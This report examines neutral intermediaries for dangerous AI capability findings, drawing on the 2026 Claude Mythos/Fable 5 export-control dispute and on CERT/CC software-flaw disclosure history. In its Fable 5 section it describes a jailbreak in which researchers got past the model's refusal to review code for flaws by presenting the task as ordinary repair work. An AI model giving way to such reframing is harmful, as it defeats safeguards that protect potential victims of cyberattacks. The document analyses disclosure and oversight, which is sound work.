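# Neutral intermediaries for dangerous AI capability findings

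## What a dangerous capability finding contains and who might hold it

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do something that would significantly help someone cause large-scale harm. The usual examples are attacks on computer systems and work towards biological or chemical weapons. Most findings come from tests that companies, governments and specialist evaluators run on new models, often in the weeks before release. At present, the company that built the model or a government agency usually receives the result, keeps it safe and decides who else learns of it.

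A neutral intermediary would do this work outside the control of both the company concerned and any government. The dispute over the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos in June 2026 made the idea topical, but it comes mainly from the older practice of coordinated disclosure of software flaws, in which a third party gives a vendor time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a reporting system in the United States, applies the vocabulary of that practice to AI. A finder discovers the capability. A coordinator takes in the report, judges how urgent it is and passes it on. A defender is a company or agency that can reduce the harm once it knows.

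Finders cannot simply publish, because the news itself may be dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information.

### How a test becomes a finding

Evaluators begin with a route to harm and ask what barriers an attacker currently faces. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, tries to derive capability thresholds from its risk models. A threshold is an ability that would remove one of those barriers and should trigger some action. The institute aims to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold.

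Testing then starts with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days. If these turn up something worrying, the institute spends another week or two on manual work, including some expert probing. The most intensive stage takes several weeks and can include a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Throughout, testers try to find the most the model can do by switching off its safeguards, training it further or connecting it to other software. As a result, they often handle a more dangerous system than any customer will.

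A high score on a capability test is not enough to judge risk, as two trials from February 2026 show. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory over eight weeks. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from the models.

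The laboratory result also became outdated quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 did better.

The field also has not settled where the line for a dangerous capability should lie. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists uplift studies with practical risk thresholds as work to be done, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the danger. A finding may show only that a developer can no longer rule out a danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not shown that the model would help people with basic science training to develop weapons, but it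 added protections because it could no longer confidently rule this out.

### Why a capability differs from a software flaw

When a vendor patches a software flaw and users install the patch, knowledge of the flaw loses most of its value, but a dangerous capability may have no patch. Much of the knowledge that makes a model useful to a vaccine researcher would also help an attacker, and developers have no reliable way to remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add filters, restrict who may use it or hold back the release, but the model still has the ability. If they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, they also lose control over most of these measures.

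The capability may also be useful. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a case in which testers discover before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers then use that capability to protect critical infrastructure. A coordinator in that position has a capability to distribute as well as information to conceal.

Training a system as strong as last year's best keeps getting cheaper, so a capability that only one company has today may soon be common. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity group SecureBio found the strongest safeguards in a handful of closed models, and warned that these offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. This changes the purpose of an embargo, an agreed period in which a finding is kept from the public so that defenders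 can act. An embargo on a software flaw can end when the flaw is patched, but an embargo on a capability can only give defenders time until other models catch up, and nobody knows how long that will be.

### One finding, four layers

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. An outside evaluator gives two groups of novices a biological task that normally requires a trained specialist. One group can use the model, and the other can use only the internet. The group with the model succeeds far more often, and the result exceeds a threshold that the company and the evaluator set beforehand.

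The timetable is realistic. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and delivered its first findings on October 30, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version with its outer filters off had refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous test. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the one with its filters off refused every request on that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and the public summary followed on December 2. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so this case was milder than the hypothetical one.

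The hypothetical finding has four layers, and they do not all need to travel together.

| Layer | What it contains | Who needs it | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The fact that the model crossed the agreed line | Company leadership, governments, other developers and, in general terms, the public | Encourage attackers to try |
| Seriousness | How much the model helped, whom it helped and how sure the evaluator is | People who decide on release; defenders who must set priorities | Point attackers to the right model and the right kind of task |
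| Evidence | Scores, participants' work, records of their exchanges with the model | A few reviewers who check the result | Spread dangerous instructions that the records contain |
| Method | The prompts, extra training and tools that brought the capability out | The developer's safety team and an independent tester | Let anyone with suitable access repeat the result |

Even the first layer carries some risk. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where knowing that something is possible is enough to guide a capable adversary. An attention hazard arises when people draw attention to a potent option that was already public. A leak of the threshold layer creates mainly idea and attention hazards, while a leak of the evidence can create a data hazard. As for the method, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research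 Priorities* (2025) treats techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially too sensitive to share, though it names some testing research as an area of mutual interest.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out early thinking among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, about who should see which findings. They would generally publish a test's purpose, broad method and main results. They would share full threat models and detailed interpretation only with trusted networks of experts, agencies and other developers. Only those who can act on specific weaknesses would learn of them until a fix exists or a set time, perhaps 12 months, has passed. But if a model crosses a threshold, the public might learn only the overall level of risk.

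That last rule can inadvertently reveal what a company found. If the company writes long reports on harmless models and short ones on the others, outsiders can infer the result from the length. An intermediary that issued the same short statement for every model would avoid this.

If such a body held only the first two layers, which are the least dangerous, it would have to take the finder's word for everything. Evaluators sometimes miss capabilities and sometimes overstate them, and nobody can catch these mistakes without seeing the evidence.

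### Receiving, holding and routing

Handling a finding involves receiving, holding and routing it. Receiving means confirming who sent the report, asking for missing information and judging how urgent it is. Holding means storing the material, controlling who can open it and eventually releasing or destroying it. Routing means deciding who learns which layer of the finding, and when.

One body need not do all three. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator could keep the method on its own machines, an intermediary could receive a summary, and a health agency could route a warning to companies that make DNA to order. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, proposes a partial version of this division. The developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report but gives them to an independent third party, which contributes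 a statement to that report. The third party receives and holds the details but has no duty to warn anybody.

Acting on a warning is a further task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* notes that a mechanism for receiving reports does not supply the capacity to respond to them. An intermediary that kept findings perfectly secure but had no working contacts among defenders would achieve little.

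### The case against leaving it to the company

Any arrangement must give the developer the method, because only the developer can change a closed model. A developer can also respond quickly, as OpenAI did when it took a week to answer SecureBio's first findings. The problem is letting the developer decide everything else too.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons a developer has to keep quiet. A report can expose trade secrets, damage the developer's reputation and increase its legal liability, while a competitor that says nothing avoids these risks. The paper adds that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often test under intense time pressure from commercial schedules, and that some report results only for models with safeguards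 already applied, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if somebody broke the safeguards. They compare this with the conduct of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

Company policies leave room to withhold findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, gives one developer half marks for sharing results because the developer mentions informing government about critical capabilities but chooses what to include and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports. This does not prove that companies habitually bury findings, and Anthropic announced its own doubts about Claude Opus 4. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing has found nothing or has withheld what it found.

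### The case against leaving it to a state

Governments can bring secret knowledge of threats to the assessment, and they have legal powers that no private body has. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* places the coordinator inside the US government. The objections to giving a government this role concern what it might do with a finding that no one else holds.

Secrecy is the most immediate problem. Officials may classify a result, and then the hospitals, software firms and foreign laboratories that could act on it never find out. Even the developer may not be told. The AI Security Institute wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might relate to national security.

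A finding about an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks also reveals a possible weapon. A government that wants to use the capability has a reason to delay telling defenders, because it can no longer break into a system once they repair it. Kolt and colleagues warn more generally that a report's intended recipients could misuse it. They list independence among the qualities a government recipient needs, along with security, technical skill and the capacity to act.

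Ministers can also pressure an agency to clear a model from a favoured national company, or to find fault with one from a company that has annoyed them. A national agency answers to its own public, so it might not warn other countries about a pathogen that would cross borders, or might warn only allies. Companies and researchers abroad would then have little reason to report to it. These arguments rest on incentives, and their strength depends on each state's laws and habits.

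### The case against adding a third party

Sending a finding through an intermediary delays the warning to defenders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a model. If an intermediary then needs a week to read the file, the company may release the model before any defender learns of the finding. Sending the first layer immediately and the rest after review would shorten the wait but cause some false alarms.

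Each additional holder of a finding also increases the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators with deep access learn ways around a model's safeguards, and how those who work for several companies can carry knowledge from one to another. They consider leaks unlikely and think ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts and separated duties, can probably contain the risk. However, they are discussing evaluators who examine particular models, and a clearinghouse that gathered findings from every company would be a much more valuable target.

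Accountability is harder to fix with better procedures. Suppose the intermediary receives the hypothetical finding, judges it minor and tells nobody, and an attack follows. Voters can remove a government and courts can punish a company, but it is unclear who would answer for a private body that keeps public dangers secret, particularly if that secrecy prevents anyone from examining its decisions. An intermediary would need some outside review, but the reviewers would also learn the secrets.

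### Four tests of independence

A body is independent if the parties whose information it holds cannot control it, whether through money, appointments, law or access. Capture is the process by which a body comes to serve a party it should be independent of. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, as staff learn which decisions keep funding and invitations coming.

Four questions make an intermediary's independence easier to judge. Who funds the body, and could it survive if its largest funder left? Who appoints its leaders, and who can dismiss them? Who can compel it to hand over what it holds, for instance by subpoena (a legal order to produce documents)? Who can withdraw the access its work depends on?

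The answers have to cover both companies and states. McCaslin and colleagues offer a government AI safety institute as an example of an independent third party, but it is independent only of the developer, not of the government that funds it and appoints its head. The evaluator in the hypothetical case might have charitable funding, a board it chose itself and good lawyers, and still fail the last test, because it can examine the model only while the company allows it. If it insists on warning defenders when the company objects, it may not get access to the next model.

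## The withdrawal of Claude Mythos in June 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and chose who could use it. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on a public version, and the US government decided what to do about it. No neutral intermediary took part in either decision.

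### Project Glasswing

Mythos can find unknown flaws in software that human experts have examined for decades, and can combine several of them into a working attack without help. When Anthropic launched the model in April, it gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 US technology and financial firms. Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

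Anthropic was therefore both finder and coordinator, and it distributed the capability itself. The first serious quarrel was over who received it. Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too, and Anthropic gave US officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

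The damage to trust came before anyone reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) dates the administration's first threat of export controls to this episode, about two weeks before it imposed them. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also pushing for controls before the public version came out.

### From launch to shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests). Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. An administration official complained to Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

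Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

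Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a national security threat that they did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both versions for everyone. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the letter meant taking both versions offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

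Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington to work with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She describes its tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair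 work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this routine defensive work and says that blocking it would make the model worse at fixing software.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model the company tried on the same task could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and several could also find the same flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow because it unlocked one kind of behaviour and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Before the launch, government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

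The best case for the government starts from Anthropic's own statements that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable. A trusted partner then got past those safeguards within two days of the launch, and officials could not know whether there were worse gaps. They could reverse a mistaken suspension, but not an attack on a bank or a power grid. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the controls were a last resort.

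This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while somebody checks. It is much weaker if Anthropic's comparison is right, because a task that Claude Haiku 4.5 can do is poor evidence that Mythos-level abilities had escaped. It also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. That decision fits better with the report by Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The suspension also harmed security, because defenders lost a tool they were using to repair their systems.

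Some of the disagreement arose because there was no agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak. Under a draft scale that Anthropic published after the dispute, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it takes an attacker no further than existing tools. Amazon's result would probably get that rating. Yet the same document lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5 should block. An official could therefore fairly conclude that the safeguards had failed, and an engineer that attackers had gained nothing. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers still grade reports about their own models.

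### What each side had seen

Lutnick's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order.

| Party | Evidence seen around June 12 | Stake in the outcome |
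|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its own tests | Investor in Anthropic, Glasswing partner, adviser to governments on security |
| Anthropic | The report it believed was the basis for the order; officials' verbal account | Maker of the model |
| US administration | Amazon's warning; its own tests, on some accounts; suspicions about Chinese access | Already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic |
| Moussouris | The Amazon paper, which Anthropic gave her | Says Anthropic does not pay her; sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee |
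| Security experts who signed an open letter against the controls | Public accounts, but not the paper | Rely on such models for defensive work |

Accounts of the government's own testing do not match. A US official told Axios that the government ran tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the NSA confirmed Amazon's finding before the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not a phone call. He pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis, according to S&P Global (2026). Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter, so any check of Amazon's finding before the order must have been quick.

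CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is also unclear. The US official said CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The two accounts may be compatible, since a strong safeguard can still have a gap that officials want closed. But neither CAISI nor Anthropic was neutral, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and Anthropic was describing a test of its own product.

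An outside expert could not easily settle the dispute once it had begun. Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert, but Axios reported that the administration regarded this person as a "radical Democrat". Nobody was responsible for keeping the jailbreak technique secret either, and Moussouris described it publicly while the two sides were still negotiating. This probably did little harm if the jailbreak was as minor as she believed, but a more dangerous method could have become public in the same way.

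### Who had the right to decide

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this decision had not followed a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Days earlier, Amodei had proposed giving the government power to stop a dangerous model in light of a third party's assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

The company had reason to worry about favouritism. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had influenced the controls.

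Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs an export licence. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter does not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications. The order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its legal basis is uncertain. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that these controls have always covered software and technology as well as physical goods. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a question to a model over the internet never receives the model itself, so it is hard to call the exchange an export. A legal technology company made a similar argument in a lawsuit it filed on June 23.

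Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped that review. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. By then the dispute was over whether the government could license AI models without a law authorizing it, which testing Fable 5 could not settle.

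### What a trusted holder of the evidence could have changed

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules because they had no shared set of facts. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center run jointly by government and industry. A neutral intermediary might have supplied the shared facts without belonging to either.

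If both sides had already trusted such a body, Amazon could have sent it the report at the same time as it told Anthropic. Fable 5 was public, so the body could have repeated the tests on it and on rival models. Anthropic had compared at least some other models by the evening of June 12, which suggests that a basic check would have taken a day or two. The body could then have given both sides the same written account of what Fable 5 did, which other models did the same and how widely the technique worked. It could also have established whether the five other companies had found anything themselves or were repeating Amazon's news. Anthropic believed that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

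This would have settled much of the dispute about evidence and narrowed the one about severity. It might also have put pressure on Anthropic, because a neutral report that the technique worked, even with a low severity rating, would have been harder to dismiss than a complaint from officials who disliked the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic says it did not refuse to resolve the issue. It later trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

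But the intermediary would have had very little time. No reporting system can stop a chief executive from mentioning a finding to a minister, and the order followed about a day later. Amazon's report also didn't cover the suspicions about China. To judge them, the intermediary would have needed secret intelligence from the government whose decision it was checking. If it had kept the list of Glasswing members, the 50 additions might not have surprised officials, but they could still have objected to the Korean firm.

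Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if an intermediary had promptly and convincingly reported that the jailbreak was minor. Only Congress and the courts can decide whether the Commerce Department may shut down a model in this way. An intermediary would therefore most plausibly have shortened or narrowed the suspension. The case that it would have prevented the suspension is weak, because the NSA wanted controls before Amazon found anything.

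### What remains unpublished

Bloomberg made the wording of the order public on June 16. Amazon's paper, the government's test results, the evidence of Chinese access and the names of the five other companies remain unpublished. Fortune (2026) noted that it is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. Lutnick partially approved Mythos's return on June 26, citing "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work on standards and releases, but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce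 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the government lifted the controls because of the new classifier or these promises.

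## The CERT Coordination Center and the disclosure of software flaws

Software security has long had the kind of outside coordinator that was missing from the dispute over Fable 5. The US Defense Department set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. The centre, part of the university's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws ever since. Its method, as summarised in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, is to keep asking what to do with the information and who else should know, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

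### One report from intake to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a stranger take over a popular internet router, and the manufacturer does not answer emails. The researcher fills in CERT/CC's reporting form. Staff try to verify the report, then decide whether to take the case. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. According to CERT/CC, anyone who submits a report accepts that the centre has the final say over coordination and what appears on its own site. However, the researcher still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

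If the centre takes the case, it contacts the manufacturer and passes on the researcher's name, unless the researcher objects. The manufacturer reads the report on an online platform called VINCE and checks whether it is accurate. The embargo normally runs for 45 days from the centre's first attempt to make contact, so a manufacturer cannot extend it by not responding.

During the embargo, the centre helps develop and test a patch, and tries to share it privately with other companies whose products contain the same code. It also makes sure the flaw has a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. A week or two before publication, it sends a draft of its advisory to the researcher and the manufacturer. They all usually publish on the agreed day. If the manufacturer has never replied, the centre tries to warn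 the other affected companies, sends the manufacturer a reminder and publishes anyway.

When the CERT Coordination Center introduced its disclosure deadline in 2000, Government Technology reported that the centre would continue to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to attack a flaw. The public would still learn that a flaw existed and how to protect against it.

### What the deadline does to a vendor

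A vendor that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to fix it quickly. The repair takes engineers away from work that earns money, and if an attacker finds the flaw, customers suffer most of the harm. Under the deadline, customers will learn of the flaw on day 45 whether or not a patch exists, and a vendor without one will have to explain why. The vendor's best option is therefore usually to have the patch ready.

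The deadline also gives people who discover flaws a reason to wait before disclosing them publicly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that when no responsible route exists, finders often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

The centre can move the publication date, and will probably publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and thinks a shorter one would not realistically help. A vendor that disagrees with the centre's assessment can have its own statement published alongside it.

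Publishing a flaw before a patch exists puts the vendor's customers at risk, because attackers read advisories too. The centre accepts some of that risk so that the next vendor takes the deadline seriously. If it extended every deadline on request, vendors would start asking for extensions routinely.

The CERT Coordination Center can be firm with vendors because they have little power over it. Researchers bring it their findings, and anyone can buy a router and test it, so a manufacturer that resents an advisory cannot cut off the reports. Outside evaluators of AI models lack this protection because they depend on developers for access.

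### When many vendors share a flaw

A flaw in a widely used component may affect hundreds of products. The companies that make those products need the patch at about the same time, because the first company to release it shows attackers where to look in the others' products. The coordinator therefore has to set a common date and decide who learns of the flaw before then.

The centre's policy allows it to share information about a flaw with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. This includes vendors whose products are unaffected, outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure it believes is at risk, and the centre's sponsors. Those sponsors are US government agencies, so the US government may learn of a flaw while the public is still exposed to it.

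Telling another company about a flaw helps more users but also makes a leak more likely. If 100 companies each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A coordinator can reduce the risk by telling some companies later or giving them less detail, but a company cannot prepare a patch until someone describes the flaw to it.

### The Tor research and the FBI

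The episode that most damaged the centre's reputation came in 2014, when two researchers from the Software Engineering Institute's CERT division planned a talk at the Black Hat security conference on how to identify users of Tor for less than $3,000. Tor is a network that hides people's locations by passing their traffic through computers run by volunteers. The conference withdrew the talk after the university's lawyers said that nobody had approved the material for release.

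Later that July the Tor Project, which maintains the software, announced that it had removed a group of hostile relays. For five months the relays had been marking traffic to identify people who visited or ran hidden sites. The project thought the relays probably belonged to the researchers, who had given it only hints about their method. Under coordinated disclosure, the researchers would have told the project the details first.

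In February 2016, a federal judge in Seattle wrote that the institute, during research on Tor funded by the Defense Department, had identified the internet address of a man accused of helping to run the drug market Silk Road 2.0. Investigators had obtained the address with a subpoena. The Tor Project had earlier accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the attack on Tor. The FBI called this inaccurate, and the university said it complied with lawful subpoenas and received no money for doing so.

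The FBI obtained data that the institute's own researchers had collected about Tor users. This does not show that anyone took a vendor's or researcher's confidential report from the centre's files. But the same institute ran the centre, and a promise of confidentiality does not override a court order. A body that keeps detailed evidence for years is more likely to be ordered to hand it over than one that passes it on and deletes its copy.

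### Meltdown, Spectre and the choice of whom to tell

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next. A malicious program could exploit the guesses to read data it should not have been able to access, such as passwords. Google researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the problem in June 2017, and academic teams found parts of it independently. The companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out that something was wrong, so the companies published on January 3 instead.

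The seven-month embargo was defensible for a flaw built into hardware, but the companies' choice of whom to tell was much less so. Intel informed large customers, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel did not inform the US government, and later told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. No evidence emerged that the Chinese government had exploited the early warning. Several smaller cloud companies and the makers of the OpenBSD operating system also received no warning, although their users were exposed.

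The CERT Coordination Center learned of the flaws at the same time as the public. In its first advisory, it told users to replace their processors, which was technically sound but impractical for almost everyone. It soon changed the advice to installing updates. With some warning, the centre could have prepared better advice and asked why the list of those notified early favoured Intel's biggest customers. But vendors were free to bypass the centre, and they did so in this case, the most important of the decade.

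### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported a flaw that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of the foundation's own developers had seen the first signs of the problem in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and could not choose between several imperfect repairs, so work stalled repeatedly for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure". During that time, nobody had found a way to exploit the flaw, and apparently no outside finder was pressing for a date.

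The reports in August made the repair urgent, and the foundation planned to release it in late October. Under the CERT Coordination Center's default timetable, the flaw would have become public on September 25, almost four weeks before the patch. This would have been a good case for an extension, because the flaw lay in PHP's core and the repair had to go through several organizations before it reached users. PHP's developers release source code, which Debian, Red Hat and others turn into the packages that people install. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the security firm Wiz approached large hosting companies that the PHP team did not know. Companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to protect sites that would not update immediately.

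Nearly 100 vendors were observing the embargo when it began to fail, two days before the planned release. On October 20 the flaws' CVE numbers started to circulate online. One person who had posted them on a forum apologised and said they had not known of any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. The foundation said it could not release the patch at once because distributors were still packaging it, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

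At 07:41 UTC on October 21, about six hours before the new release time, the software company Chainguard published repaired versions of PHP. Anyone could then compare these with the old versions to see what had changed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that a lot was already public, and that he had told the group immediately. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Barnes (2026) sides with Adermann in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that somebody is always probing.

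Later evidence supports Lorenc a little. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on October 17. The CERT Coordination Center also treats active exploitation as a reason to publish early, but it makes that decision itself after weighing everyone's position. Chainguard gained six hours for users of its versions, but it exposed everyone still waiting for a fix.

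Chainguard's experience a few days earlier matters more for AI. On October 16 one of the original researchers gave the company a vague hint that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself in a few hours, using its own tools and an advanced AI model with a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities. Bostrom's idea hazard is a much more practical concern now that a model can do the searching. A coordinator can no longer assume that keeping the technical details private will keep a secret safe.

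Observers disagree on whether the embargo succeeded. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that it largely held and probably prevented many break-ins, though the difficulty of exploiting the flaws also helped. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) calls the process a model in some ways but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the industry overreacted.

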